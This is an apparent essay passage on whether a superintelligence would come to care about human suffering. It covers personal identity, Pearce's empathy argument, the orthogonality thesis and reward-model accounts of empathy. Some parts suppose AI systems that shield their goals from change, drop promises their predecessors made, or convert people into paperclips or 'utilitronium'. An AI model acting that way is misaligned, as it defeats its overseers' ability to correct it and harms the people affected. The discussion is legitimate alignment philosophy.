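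Reductionism can also weaken commitments that humans would want a machine to keep. Parfit argues in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that psychological links come in degrees, and that when they grow weak, a later self may be less bound by an earlier self's promises. A system that rewrote itself every few months might use this argument to excuse itself from promises its predecessors had made to us.

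### The view that there is only one subject

Arnold Zuboff, a philosopher at University College London, and Daniel Kolak, an American philosopher, defend the much stronger view that there is only one subject of experience and that everybody is that subject. If they are right, the identity reading is true of any conscious superintelligence, whatever it believes about itself.

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, asks you to imagine lying unconscious beside your exact duplicate while someone exchanges bits of the two bodies, one at a time. No single swap, such as one of a few cells from the left knee, seems enough to make you change places with your duplicate. Yet once all the bits have been exchanged, you seem to have changed places. Zuboff says that you will wake up in both places, because you had both bodies all along.

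Zuboff finds support in people whose surgeons have cut the main bridge of nerves between the two halves of the brain to relieve epilepsy. *An Introduction to Universalism* describes experiments from the 1960s in which researchers showed different things to each half, and the patient seemed to have two experiences at once, each excluding the other. Zuboff thinks that one person has both. If one person can have two unconnected experiences inside a single skull, then experiences in separate skulls can also belong to one person. For Zuboff, an experience is mine simply because it is immediate, *here* and *now* and felt from the inside. Nadia's toothache is immediate in the same way, so in his view it is also mine.

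Kolak reaches the same conclusion in *I Am You* (2004) by examining the borders between people one by one. Nadia and Tom have different bodies, memories and locations. Kolak accepts these borders but argues that similar ones can run through one person's life without making her two people. A woman who remembers nothing of her first two years, for instance, can still be the person who lived them. He calls his view open individualism. The ordinary view is closed individualism, and the view that there are no lasting subjects is empty individualism. Śāntideva's reviser is closest to empty individualism, since he denies that suffering has an owner, while Kolak holds that all suffering has the same owner.

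Zuboff, whom Closer To Truth's *Arnold Zuboff* credits with first formulating the Sleeping Beauty problem, a well-known puzzle about probability, also has a probability argument. A simplified version goes like this. A million guests are asleep in a hotel, and the manager tosses a fair coin. On heads she wakes all of them. On tails she draws one room number and wakes only that guest. You wake up. On heads this was certain to happen, and on tails it had one chance in a million, so the probability of heads is now

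1 / (1 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.999999.

Zuboff argues that the ordinary view of persons makes your existence very unlikely. On that view, you exist only because one particular sperm met one particular egg, and the same had to happen for your parents, your grandparents and so on. If there is only one subject, however, you would have existed whoever had been born. Since you do exist, he concludes that it is overwhelmingly likely that there is only one subject.

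The two cases differ because the hotel guests existed before the coin toss and could have missed out, but nobody was waiting to be born as Nadia. Zuboff could reply that the argument only needs your existence to be likely on one view and unlikely on the other. But then the argument also supports other views. If the universe is large enough for every possible combination of genes to occur somewhere, your existence was practically certain, even if everyone is a separate person. And for a reductionist, there is no deep fact about *you* that needs explaining. Zuboff's thought experiment with the duplicate has the same weakness, since Parfit would say that once we know which bits went where, there is nothing further to find out about where you are. Overall, the arguments for a single subject are clever but not very convincing.

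Even if the view were true, it would offer humans little protection by itself. Torturers and their victims would already be one subject, and torture still happens. On Zuboff's view, the subject feels Nadia's pain only as part of Nadia's experience, so a machine could be the same subject as Nadia without her toothache being among the machine's own experiences. To be moved by her pain, it would have to believe the theory and act on it. If it did, it might see hurting Nadia to spare Tom as no different from enduring a dentist's appointment to avoid worse pain later. That ignores the separateness of persons, the principle that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, although a gain can make up for a loss within one person's life.

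### Nagel's burn ward

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that pain like Nadia's gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, but he didn't reach this view by treating people as a single self. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines lying in hospital, badly burned, after being rescued from a fire. He wants morphine, and the man in the next bed says he hopes they will both get some. Nagel then supposes that he can't understand this. He sees why the man wants morphine for himself, but not why he would want any for Nagel, unless Nagel's groaning bothers him.

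Nagel finds this attitude bizarre. When he thinks of himself from outside, as one person among many, he can set aside the fact that the pain is his, and it seems no less awful. From that standpoint he thinks that the pain is bad and that anyone who can stop it has a reason to, not only that Nagel has a reason to want morphine. Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral. A reason that refers back to the person who has it, such as Tom's reason to keep his own promise, is agent-relative.

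Priest and colleagues notice the likeness between Nagel and a fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator, rGyal tshab, who read Śāntideva's verses without the claim that persons are unreal. On his reading, suffering is bad in itself and nobody is special, so anyone who gives priority to his own suffering has to explain why. Priest and colleagues object that this assumes its conclusion. Suffering is always someone's, so anyone who calls it bad in itself has already assumed that it is bad no matter whose it is.

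The objection applies to Nagel too, but he wasn't offering a proof. The burn ward makes the alternative look strange, and someone who doesn't find it strange could remain unconvinced. But his argument has an advantage over the others because it doesn't depend on any contested theory of what a person is. If it works, a machine could recognize a reason to help Nadia while knowing that it wasn't Nadia, so the argument supports care without merging better than it supports the identity reading.

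### Whether pains need subjects

Williams attacked Śāntideva's argument in *Altruism and Reality* (1998), in a chapter subtitled "How Śāntideva Destroyed the Bodhisattva Path". He thinks there can't be a pain without someone who has it. "Nadia has a toothache" sounds as though it relates two things, Nadia and an ache, but for Williams it describes a state she is in or a change she is undergoing. A toothache that nobody has would then be like a limp without a leg. He thinks even a robot might feel pain, but the pain would still belong to the robot.

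Siderits replies on Śāntideva's behalf that the argument doesn't require pains that exist apart from any sentient being. In everyday terms every pain belongs to someone, he says, but this way of speaking is a convention and doesn't describe anything ultimate. He adds that Williams holds two views of pain that are hard to reconcile. Williams says that pain's nature is simply to hurt, but he also defines it partly by what it does for a creature, such as getting its attention and making it act. If the role defines the pain, Siderits argues, then the hurting depends on whatever fills that role, and pain is as much a construction as the person is. He may be right, but this hardly helps Śāntideva, who needs pains to be more real than people.

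Williams also argues that I can put myself first as long as there is any difference between me and Archibald, even a conventional one. To block this, Śāntideva would have to deny even the conventional difference between people, and then a bodhisattva couldn't tell whom to help. *Two concepts of altruism* (2010), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, presents a related worry, that altruism needs real others and disappears along with egoism. Scheler had made much the same complaint about Schopenhauer.

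Siderits answers by explaining why we have the convention. A small child who is told "you'll be sorry tomorrow" doesn't care about the person who will suffer tomorrow. We teach children to identify with their future selves because this prevents a lot of suffering. For example, someone who thinks of future gum disease as their own will floss to prevent it. But if the convention is meant to prevent suffering, we can improve on it. Often the sufferer I can best help is me, but sometimes it is a stranger, and then helping the stranger serves the same purpose. On this account a bodhisattva can still tell people apart, but she uses the distinction to find out where help is needed, not to decide whose suffering matters.

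Wetlesen (2002) gives a different reply in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*. He thinks Williams overlooks the possibility that a conventional self could be more than an individual. According to Harris, Wetlesen takes Śāntideva to mean a holistic self, which includes the selves of others as parts of one's own. Harris doubts that the verses about ownerless suffering support this reading, and he is probably right. But it fits the older version of the poem, with its example of the hand and foot, rather well.

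### Apathy as an alternative

Stephen Harris grants Śāntideva's claim that there is no lasting self but asks why this should make anybody kinder. If Tom stops believing that he has a lasting self, he might care about Nadia as much as he used to care about himself, but he might instead care about himself as little as he used to care about strangers. Premise 6 is only that there is reason to prevent either all suffering or none, so it doesn't rule out there being no reason to prevent any.

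Śāntideva's answer is premise 7, that everyone agrees suffering should stop. Harris points out that most people also agree it isn't wrong to give one's own welfare some priority. Śāntideva uses the unreality of selves to discredit this second belief but not the first. Yet people may think suffering should stop only because they think it happens to someone. To test this, Harris imagines a world where suffering exists only as flashes connected to no other mental event, and asks whether anyone ought to get rid of them. He finds that he has no intuition about it. He may be too quick here, since plenty of people would probably press a button to stop the flashes, just in case, but few would say everyone agrees that the flashes should stop.

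Śāntideva could say that the close connections between Tom today and Tom next week give Tom a reason to look after his future. But they would then give him more reason to look after himself than to look after Nadia. If the connections don't matter, he loses that reason to care about himself next week and has not yet been given another. Siderits avoids this problem by treating the badness of suffering as more basic than persons. The connections then matter only as a guide to where Tom's help will be most effective. Harris thinks Siderits still needs to argue that suffering nobody has is bad.

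Harris suspects that Śāntideva's verses on the self were never meant as a proof. In *Altruism in the Charnel Ground*, which compares Śāntideva with Parfit, he finds it striking that the argument appears in a chapter that otherwise consists of meditations. A monk who notices that he is becoming attached to himself can reflect that there is no self. If he notices that he no longer cares about people, he can think about their suffering instead. These reflections work for someone who has already decided to help everyone. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that already cared about people might become more impartial by studying Śāntideva, but one that didn't care would have no obvious reason to start caring.

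### Why an agent might keep the boundary

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard grants Parfit his metaphysics for the sake of argument. She says she still has reasons to regard herself as the same agent as the one who will occupy her body in the future, and that these reasons are "not metaphysical, but practical". She first asks why you think of yourself as one person at a single moment. You may want both to stay in bed and to catch the train, but you have only one body, so you have to settle the conflict and act as one person. Acting also takes time, so someone who starts a degree or a marriage has to think of herself as the same person who will carry it on.

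*Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019) explains that Korsgaard sees the self as a construction that agents need, not something they discover in the world. She traces her disagreement with utilitarians to their emphasis on what happens to us and whether it pleases us, whereas Kantians emphasize what we do. It can seem arbitrary to care who feels a pleasure or pain if a person is mainly a place where such feelings occur, but less so if she is someone with a life to run.

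Anomaly (2008) disputes this in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, arguing that Kantian replies to Parfit fail. One might doubt, for instance, that an agent has any special reason to favour itself just because it must treat itself as a unit. Korsgaard wasn't defending selfishness, and elsewhere she argues that people can share reasons. But if she is right that agents need a boundary, a superintelligence would need one too, and it would probably enclose whatever the system acts with. That might include thousands of copies, several data centres and a fleet of delivery vans. It would include humans only to the extent that the system acted through them, which few people who hope for the identity reading have in mind.

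The philosopher Mark Johnston thinks Parfit misunderstood what ordinary concern depends on. In "Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves" (1997), he argues that people's concern for themselves, their friends and their children doesn't depend on believing in some deep further fact about identity. Nadia looked after her teeth before she had heard of any such theory, so she needn't stop if it turns out to be false.

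Johnston also objects to a form of argument he finds in Parfit, that if identity just consists in certain smaller facts, then only those facts can matter. Johnston points out that a toothache may just consist in the movements of particles, and no single movement matters to anyone. If the argument were sound, nothing would matter. Parfit replied that he meant it only for cases like identity, where the larger fact adds nothing except a choice of words. Johnston allows that in the divided-brain case it would be reasonable for Nadia to extend her self-concern to Ann and Beth, but he denies that such a bizarre case shows what matters in ordinary ones.

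In *Surviving Death* (2010), Mark Johnston suggests that who we are depends partly on whom we are disposed to identify with. A truly good person, who cares about everyone's future as she does about her own, would therefore live on in the people who come after her. Few philosophers have accepted this. Even if it is true, a machine would have to care about humans before it could count them as itself.

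Śāntideva could safely say that everyone agrees suffering should stop, because his readers were monks who suffered and wanted their suffering to end. A superintelligence may not agree. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems could accept that it has no lasting self and carry on proving them. It could follow Parfit and be content for its copies to prove them instead. It might even understand why Nagel finds his neighbour's pain awful, though the pain conflicts with none of its goals. If Zuboff persuaded it that Nadia's toothache was its own, it would still have no wish to cure the toothache.

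## Whether complete understanding of suffering brings concern

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce argues that a mind that knew everything about suffering, including how it feels, couldn't stay indifferent to it. He would say that a system with no wish to cure Nadia's toothache hadn't fully understood it. If he is right, a superintelligence that understood us well enough would care about our suffering even if nobody had given it kind goals or convinced it of a theory about persons.

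### Pearce's argument

Pearce begins with a sceptic who points out that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests. They know that their victims suffer, and they don't care. Pearce replies that they know it only in a thin sense, because a mind can represent another mind more or less fully. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence includes representing the world adequately. A mind that could learn nothing about some fundamental feature of the world wouldn't be superintelligent.
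2. Experience is such a feature. It is as much a fact that Nadia is in pain as that an electron has a certain mass.
3. Nobody can represent a pain adequately from the outside. One has to have it, or something just like it.
4. Pain matters by its nature to whoever has it, and moves them to end it.
5. So a superintelligence, which represents everyone's pain adequately, is moved by everyone's pain as by its own.

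To support premise 3, Pearce imagines a tribe blind from birth. One member takes a drug that makes him see colours, and he comes back convinced that this matters enormously. The others reason extremely well, but they have no idea what he is talking about, and more reasoning won't help them. Pearce thinks a computer without experiences is in the same position regarding pain.

He supports premise 4 with the example of pulling your hand out of a fire, which you do without first settling whether an "ought" can follow from an "is". He doubts that "I'm in agony, but the agony doesn't matter" even makes sense, and infers that anyone who thinks your agony doesn't matter hasn't adequately represented it.

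Pearce acknowledges that people mostly act to relieve their own pain, and that everyone may want to be happy without wanting the same for others. He notes that Genghis Khan wasn't trying to make everyone happy. But he regards self-centredness as an illusion that natural selection favoured. Each of us seems to be at the centre of the world, and he thinks a mind without this bias would give every point of view its proper weight.

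### What Pearce concedes

The conclusion doesn't cover a machine that feels nothing. Pearce accepts that such a machine might treat people well or badly, depending on its programming. It might even convert all the matter within its reach into something blissful or something in agony, without knowing the difference. Pearce also believes that digital computers will never be conscious, though he admits this isn't a mainstream view. If he is right, his argument offers no reassurance about any superintelligence that runs on them.

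Even a mind that felt our pain might not leave us as we are. Pearce finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living in their current form. It might rearrange your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". It might go further, since classical utilitarians, who want the most total happiness, seem committed to turning everything into "utilitronium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as it can. Pearce notes that this would mean the extinction of intelligent life.

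In a 2013 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, someone asked Pearce how likely such an outcome was. He replied that he didn't trust his own judgement, but that the odds were better than one in a million.

### The walled-off model

A commenter called shminux asked this after arguing with Pearce about whether understanding suffering has to change what an agent wants. Pearce suspected that they meant different things by "understand". In his sense, understanding a bat requires knowing at first hand how echolocation feels, not just predicting where the bat will fly. He agreed that a psychopath can sometimes predict people better than they can predict themselves, but argued that if the psychopath could represent a victim's point of view as though it were his own, harming the victim would be like harming himself.

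Shminux accepted that a perfect model of another being might affect the goals of the system that held it, but he didn't see why it had to, and as a designer he would treat such an effect as a bug. If he were building a machine to make paperclips, he would keep its models of humans separate from its goal, much as programmers run a suspicious program in a "sandbox", a closed-off area from which it can't alter the rest of the computer. The machine could then use its model of a suffering man to predict what he would do next without acquiring the goal of helping him. Shminux thought that psychopaths already treat their models of other people this way, which is a claim about human brains that experiments can test.

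He then said that either nobody could build a secure enough sandbox or nothing inside one would count as a real first-person perspective. He guessed that Pearce meant the second and was willing to grant it. But in that case, he said, a sensible designer would leave first-person perspectives out, and so would a superintelligence that wanted to keep its goals.

Others in the discussion raised the grimmer possibility that, to predict a suffering man accurately, the machine might need to simulate him in such detail that the simulation suffered too. There would then be one more sufferer, inside the machine, but it would go on making paperclips if the simulated man had no influence on its plans. This falls short of the experience reading because the pain would belong to the simulated man, not to the machine.

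### Whether Pearce has redefined "understand"

Pearce's demand for first-hand knowledge is reasonable. People who have had kidney stones are probably right to say that those who haven't, even urologists, don't understand the pain. But the argument requires both that the superintelligence know how the pain feels and that the pain affect its choices as it affects the sufferer's.

Someone can understand suffering completely without being concerned about it. A sergeant who went through a brutal initiation as a recruit may run the same one for new recruits, even though he knows firsthand how it feels. Similarly, a man who knows all about hangovers may still pour himself a fourth whisky, even though he will be the one who has the hangover.

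Pearce could reply that pain fades in memory, and that the sergeant would stop if he felt the recruits' pain at full strength as it happened. The sergeant probably would stop, but he would do so because he was in pain himself, and he might have learned very little new about the recruits.

If adequate representation includes the urge to make the pain stop, premise 4 holds but premise 1 becomes doubtful. A superintelligence plausibly has to know about pain, but it is much less plausible that it has to be in pain, or that being in pain would make it more intelligent. A surgeon, for example, would be worse at her job if she felt every incision as her patients would without an anaesthetic.

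Another participant in the LessWrong discussion applied the same redefinition to an imaginary creature that finds paperclips as compelling as we find happiness. If understanding a feeling means being moved by it, anybody who fully understood this creature would start making paperclips. Pearce could answer, as he believes, that only pleasure and pain matter by their nature. But that is a claim about value that doesn't follow from what intelligence is, so it needs its own argument.

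Pearce's reply to shminux works mainly by redefining "understand", although the redefinition starts from something true. The reply does support the claim that a mind that felt everybody's pain at full strength, and had no easier way to get rid of it, would probably try to end the suffering that caused it. It doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to be such a mind.

A reader who defended Pearce online argued that understanding suffering would lead to concern because a full-spectrum superintelligence would no longer believe that people are separate subjects and, if rational, would aim at the wellbeing of all sentient creatures. This makes the argument depend on a view like Kolak's or Zuboff's, but a mind could feel other people's pain vividly without holding one. Pearce conceded on LessWrong that if a superintelligent paperclip maker is feasible, the orthogonality thesis is most likely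 true.

### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else.

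One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. People might get in its way, so it would have a reason to learn what frightens them, what hurts them and what they will do to stop the pain. It could become the world's leading expert on human suffering for this purpose without caring that anyone suffers.

The thesis draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Tom may believe that Nadia is in agony and that a dentist could help her, but on Hume's view he won't act unless he also wants something, such as for her pain to end. A follower of Hume can agree with Pearce that Nadia's own pain moves her, since being in pain normally involves wanting it to stop, but denies that knowing about her pain must make somebody else want it to stop.

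Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, however. Even if some beliefs can move an agent by themselves, the sand-counter's desire to count sand might be strong enough to override them. It might be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

He also argues that most agents have a reason to protect their goals. If the sand-counter came to want something else, it would probably count less sand, which would be a loss by its present standards. If it foresaw that feeling human pain would make it more compassionate, it would have a reason to avoid feeling any, and might build shminux's sandbox for itself. Bostrom allows that an agent might still change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might also do so because it already had the final goal of becoming compassionate, but then it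 would have had some concern for compassion from the start.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any final goal, with some exceptions. For example, an agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is won't get much done. Because of such cases, he thinks the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, so he defends this narrower version.

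He mainly argues that anyone who denies this must accept some very strong claims. If no superintelligence could have the goal of counting sand, a society that badly wanted to build one with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. He also asks us to imagine an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. It could be connected to a far less intelligent program whose goal is to get sand counted. The program would query the oracle about each possible action and pick the one that gets the most sand counted. Together, the oracle and the program would be a superintelligence with the goal of counting sand.

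Someone who shares Pearce's view could reply that an oracle would need to feel human pain to predict human behaviour, and that feeling it would lead the oracle to lie to protect us. This would mean that nobody could ever build a superintelligence that simply answered questions honestly, whatever its makers did to prevent the lying. That is hard to believe, especially since the oracle is supposed to be able to make good predictions.

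The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, though, and people also want to know which are likely. Armstrong acknowledges that he hasn't proved his thesis for machines that humans could build. The American philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to notice what is relevant to the truth and learning to notice what is relevant to ethics may depend on each other. If so, very capable systems might tend to become responsive to ethical considerations, even if it were possible to build one that wasn't.

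Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers that being able to work out what one ought to do is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best papers in moral philosophy and want only paperclips. Railton's suggestion therefore doesn't refute the thesis, though it could still be right about how learning usually goes. On that question, Dung points to current practice, in which engineers can train systems to become very good at pursuing almost any score, even a pointless one. A system trained on a badly chosen score in a video game may circle forever, collecting points. He leaves open whether engineers could train all the abilities of a superintelligence with an equally arbitrary score.

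### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Nagel and Parfit disagree with Hume's view that reasons depend on what an agent already wants. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues against it using the example of a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference".

The man cares a great deal, and equally, about all his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a calendar convention.

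Parfit thinks this man is irrational, and it is hard to disagree. But the man wants to avoid pain only on the other six days, and he isn't failing to get what he wants. So if he is irrational, something must be wrong with the want itself. By analogy, a superintelligence indifferent to suffering might be irrational too, in which case a fully rational one would care.

Bostrom says only that the man need not be unintelligent, and takes no position on whether he is irrational. The man could be brilliant at chess, make a fortune on the stock market and negotiate well. People who worry about superintelligence worry about what it will be able to do, so Parfit's example should not reassure them.

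The example is also a problem for Pearce. Parfit's man knows exactly what pain is like on a Tuesday, because he has lived through hundreds of them. If he is at fault, it is for what he cares about rather than what he understands. On Monday, his idea of Wednesday's pain is as faint as his idea of Tuesday's, yet he cares about Wednesday's. So Pearce could not explain the man's indifference by saying that he has only a faint idea of the next day's pain.

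Even if the man is irrational, his mistake concerns his own pain. Extending the point to Nadia's pain requires arguing that ignoring a pain because it is somebody else's is as arbitrary as ignoring it because it falls on a Tuesday. Nagel uses the burn ward example to try to make that seem plausible. But many people who find the Tuesday man absurd don't think it absurd to dread their own operation more than a stranger's.

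If the argument succeeds, there are moral truths about suffering that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover. According to Dung, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has described how this could make a superintelligence moral. It would know that it ought to help Nadia, and according to moral internalism, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it. Both assumptions are fairly popular among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45% for the opposite view. But many internalists hold only that moral judgements move people who are rational or psychologically normal, and a machine might be neither.

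Dung replies that even the strongest internalism wouldn't protect anyone. A professor might give excellent moral advice and write admired books on ethics without ever feeling the slightest inclination to act on any of it. A strong internalist accepts that such a person could exist but says she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. He would say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips.

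Pearce has to treat the machine in much the same way. If it takes Nadia apart for her iron, he can say that it never adequately represented her pain. That may be true in his sense of "adequately represented", but it doesn't help Nadia.

### Whether the machine has to feel anything

Only the experience reading requires a machine that feels. The machine would have to be conscious, meaning that it has experiences. Some of those experiences would have to be unpleasant, since a mind could perhaps see colours and hear music without finding anything unpleasant. And our pain would have to cause it to feel something similar. Language models have internal patterns that correspond to emotions, but such a pattern could track pain without being painful, just as a patient's chart does.

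Pearce denies that digital computers could ever meet these conditions, for an unusual reason. Different parts of the brain process the colour, shape and movement of a ball, yet we experience a single red ball rolling past, and nobody knows how the brain combines them. Pearce conjectures that it does so through quantum coherence, in which many particles briefly share one physical state, and that a classical computer can't, because each of its parts has a definite state of its own. He acknowledges the main objection, which is the physicist Max Tegmark's calculation that such states would last about a tenth of a trillionth of a second in something as warm as a brain. Most people think this is too short to be of any use, but Pearce suggests that conscious experience might consist of a very rapid series of these states.

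Pearce also argued that machines without consciousness would be bad at understanding people, because they couldn't take up another's point of view. This was easier to believe in 2012, before language models could explain jokes, guess at people's motives and write tactful letters of condolence. Either these models are conscious, in which case Pearce is wrong about digital computers, or a good deal of social skill doesn't require consciousness. In the second case, a superintelligence could become very good at dealing with people without feeling what they feel. Pearce did recommend staying agnostic about whether robots would acquire such skills, and he warned against underestimating unconscious machines.

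In 2025 and 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether a machine could be conscious. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reported a survey of 582 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 25% chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on consciousness, but the experts disagreed too. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed checking AI systems for features that leading theories of consciousness treat as important, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available to many processes at once. This approach assumes that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness. The British neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that it probably isn't, and that consciousness may depend on being alive. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote,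 in a new statement of the character and values it wanted its Claude models to have, that it was uncertain whether Claude had any kind of consciousness.

On either view, greater intelligence alone wouldn't make a machine feel our pain. If Seth is right, more computation may never produce feeling. If the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, a machine could be conscious and still not hurt when Nadia does. Somebody would probably have to add that response on purpose, and they would first have to decide whether it was acceptable to build something that suffered whenever any of eight billion people did.

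## Whether empathy comes free from modelling others on oneself

Some AI researchers think nobody would have to build empathy into an AI. They expect a mind that learns to predict people to react to people's pain as a side effect, because the most efficient way to predict someone is to reuse the machinery one already has for oneself. For example, Tom can guess whether Nadia, who has a toothache, will eat a bowl of ice cream by imagining eating it with a toothache himself. Imagining this is slightly unpleasant, so he ends up disliking her toothache a little, even if he only wanted to predict what she would do.

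Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a short version of this argument in November 2025. Talking to Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he suggested that companies should aim for an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning anything that can feel. He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too. As evidence he cited people's having some empathy for animals, which he believes comes from modelling others "with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves". He called this the most efficient thing to do.

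Efficiency could explain why a mind would use one circuit to model both itself and other people, but not why it would care about those people. Tom, for example, could be delighted to work out that Nadia will leave her ice cream.

### How a selfish reward could spill over

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) had already proposed a mechanism that would produce the caring. A brain gets only a few basic signals about what is good or bad for it, such as sweetness or a burn. But it has to judge an enormous number of situations, including ones it only imagines while planning. So it uses the situations it has been in to train a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a situation will be.

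The reward model works on the brain's world model, not on raw sights and sounds. The world model describes each situation in a compressed code and gives similar situations similar codes. A brain that stored every concept twice, once for itself and once for everybody else, would need at least twice as much space and twice as much experience to learn from. Millidge therefore expects "I have a toothache" and "Nadia has a toothache" to share much of their code. If the reward model has learned that the first is bad, it will probably rate the second as bad too. The brain's basic rewards are entirely selfish, so he calls this concern for other people's pain a misgeneralization.

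A toy example makes this easier to follow. Suppose Tom's reward model looks at only two features of a situation, whether somebody is in pain and whether that pain is his. Each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, and the model predicts

reward = w × (pain) + v × (pain and it is mine).

So far Tom has learned only from his own pain, which has a reward of −1. Both features are present whenever he hurts, so any w and v that add up to −1 fit his experience. He doesn't mind Nadia's pain if w = 0 and v = −1, but he minds it as much as his own if w = −1 and v = 0.

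Learning methods often favour small weights, for instance by making w² + v² as small as possible. Each of those two extreme solutions gives a total of 1. An even split, w = v = −0.5, gives 0.5, the lowest possible, so Tom ends up with that. When he sees Nadia in pain, the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, and his model predicts −0.5. He therefore minds her pain half as much as his own, although he has never learned anything about it.

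Tom uses this number to choose what to do, so a machine could have it without feeling anything. It is relevant to the motivation reading rather than the experience reading, and it is only half as strong as the motivation reading requires.

It does have one advantage over the wince, which Tom could escape by leaving the room. Suppose he uses the reward model to compare ringing the dentist with going next door. If he goes next door, he will still know that Nadia is in pain, so the first feature stays at 1 and the plan scores −0.5. Ringing the dentist scores 0 if it works. He can avoid the bad score without helping her only if he forgets about her or never thinks about her. People do this. A commenter on Millidge's essay said that watching how hamburger meat is produced would probably put him off burgers, so he doesn't think about it, because he likes burgers.

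Millidge says his theory predicts that empathy will increase with similarity, since similar beings get similar codes. People seem to empathize more with their own group than with outsiders, and more with closely related species than with distant ones. He also cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever that gave them food if it also shocked another rat. But an instinct that evolved to protect relatives and allies would probably produce the same pattern, so these findings don't show that empathy is a by-product of modelling others on oneself.

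### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organization Astera, thinks the mistake would correct itself almost at once. In a comment on Millidge's essay, he gave the example of chocolate. If I see you eating chocolate, my reward model might predict a reward for me. But I don't taste any chocolate, so the prediction is wrong, and the reward model learns from the error.

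The same thing happens to Tom. His model predicts −0.5 when Nadia has a toothache, but nothing bad happens to him, so the actual reward is 0. To predict this correctly, w has to be 0. His own pain still requires w + v = −1, so v has to be −1. Tom then doesn't mind Nadia's pain at all. If each of her toothaches corrects a tenth of the error in w, w goes from −0.5 to −0.45, then to about −0.41, and after 22 toothaches it is just under a tenth of what it was. Toothaches of his own in between would slow this down but not stop it.

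*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) uses food to argue that modelling others on oneself does not automatically produce empathy. Tofu and feta look alike, and you can pick up either with a fork, but an adult who has tasted both has a separate opinion of each and doesn't like feta just because he likes tofu. Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with his friend Ahmed eating it. Both events involve tofu, but only the first leaves Byrnes full, so his world model has to distinguish them to make useful predictions, such as whether he will need lunch. Once it does, his reward model can learn to value one and ignore the other.

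This also weakens the argument from efficiency. Tom can be selfish without storing every concept twice, which would be wasteful. He can store "toothache" once and add a note about whose it is. He needs that note anyway to know whether he or Nadia should go to the dentist.

Byrnes accepts parts of Millidge's account. A child who loves tofu and has never heard of feta might look forward to his first piece of feta until he tastes it or someone tells him what it is. A baby who likes hugs might, in the same way, briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. Byrnes also agrees that imagining oneself in another person's place is useful and that minds will do it by default, though a torturer can do it too. He agrees as well that thoughts about one's own happiness and thoughts about someone else's will always activate some of the same neurons.

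In the toy example, the "pain" feature is 1 for both Tom's pain and Nadia's, before and after he learns to ignore hers. Someone who found the feature active for both people's pain would therefore learn nothing about w, which determines whether he cares about hers. The same caution applies to a good deal of other evidence, including brain regions that respond both to one's own pain and to other people's.

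### Flinching and good habits

Several commenters on Byrnes's post thought that empathy might come free in some other way. Jan Kulveit argued that other people are the most important and least predictable part of our surroundings, and that each of us has a brain, which is an excellent device for simulating a human. When Tom uses his own brain to simulate Nadia, he activates some of the machinery behind his own feelings, so he feels something similar to what she feels.

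Another commenter replied with an example from strategy games. When he makes a surprise comeback against a stronger player, he vividly imagines his opponent's dismay and chuckles. He is reacting to the dismay he simulates, and he doubts a more accurate simulation would change his reaction. This is a fairly strong objection, because if simulating a feeling were enough to share it, winning would make him miserable.

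Byrnes answered Kulveit by asking why noticing that two situations are similar should transfer a feeling from one to the other. If you enjoy the sensation of a fork sliding into tofu, you can reasonably expect to enjoy sliding it into feta. But if you enjoy picking up tofu only because you like the taste, the similar sensation gives you no reason to want feta. Likewise, a sociopath who sees someone punch Ahmed may be reminded of being punched himself. He disliked that because it hurt, and this punch doesn't hurt him, so it doesn't bother him.

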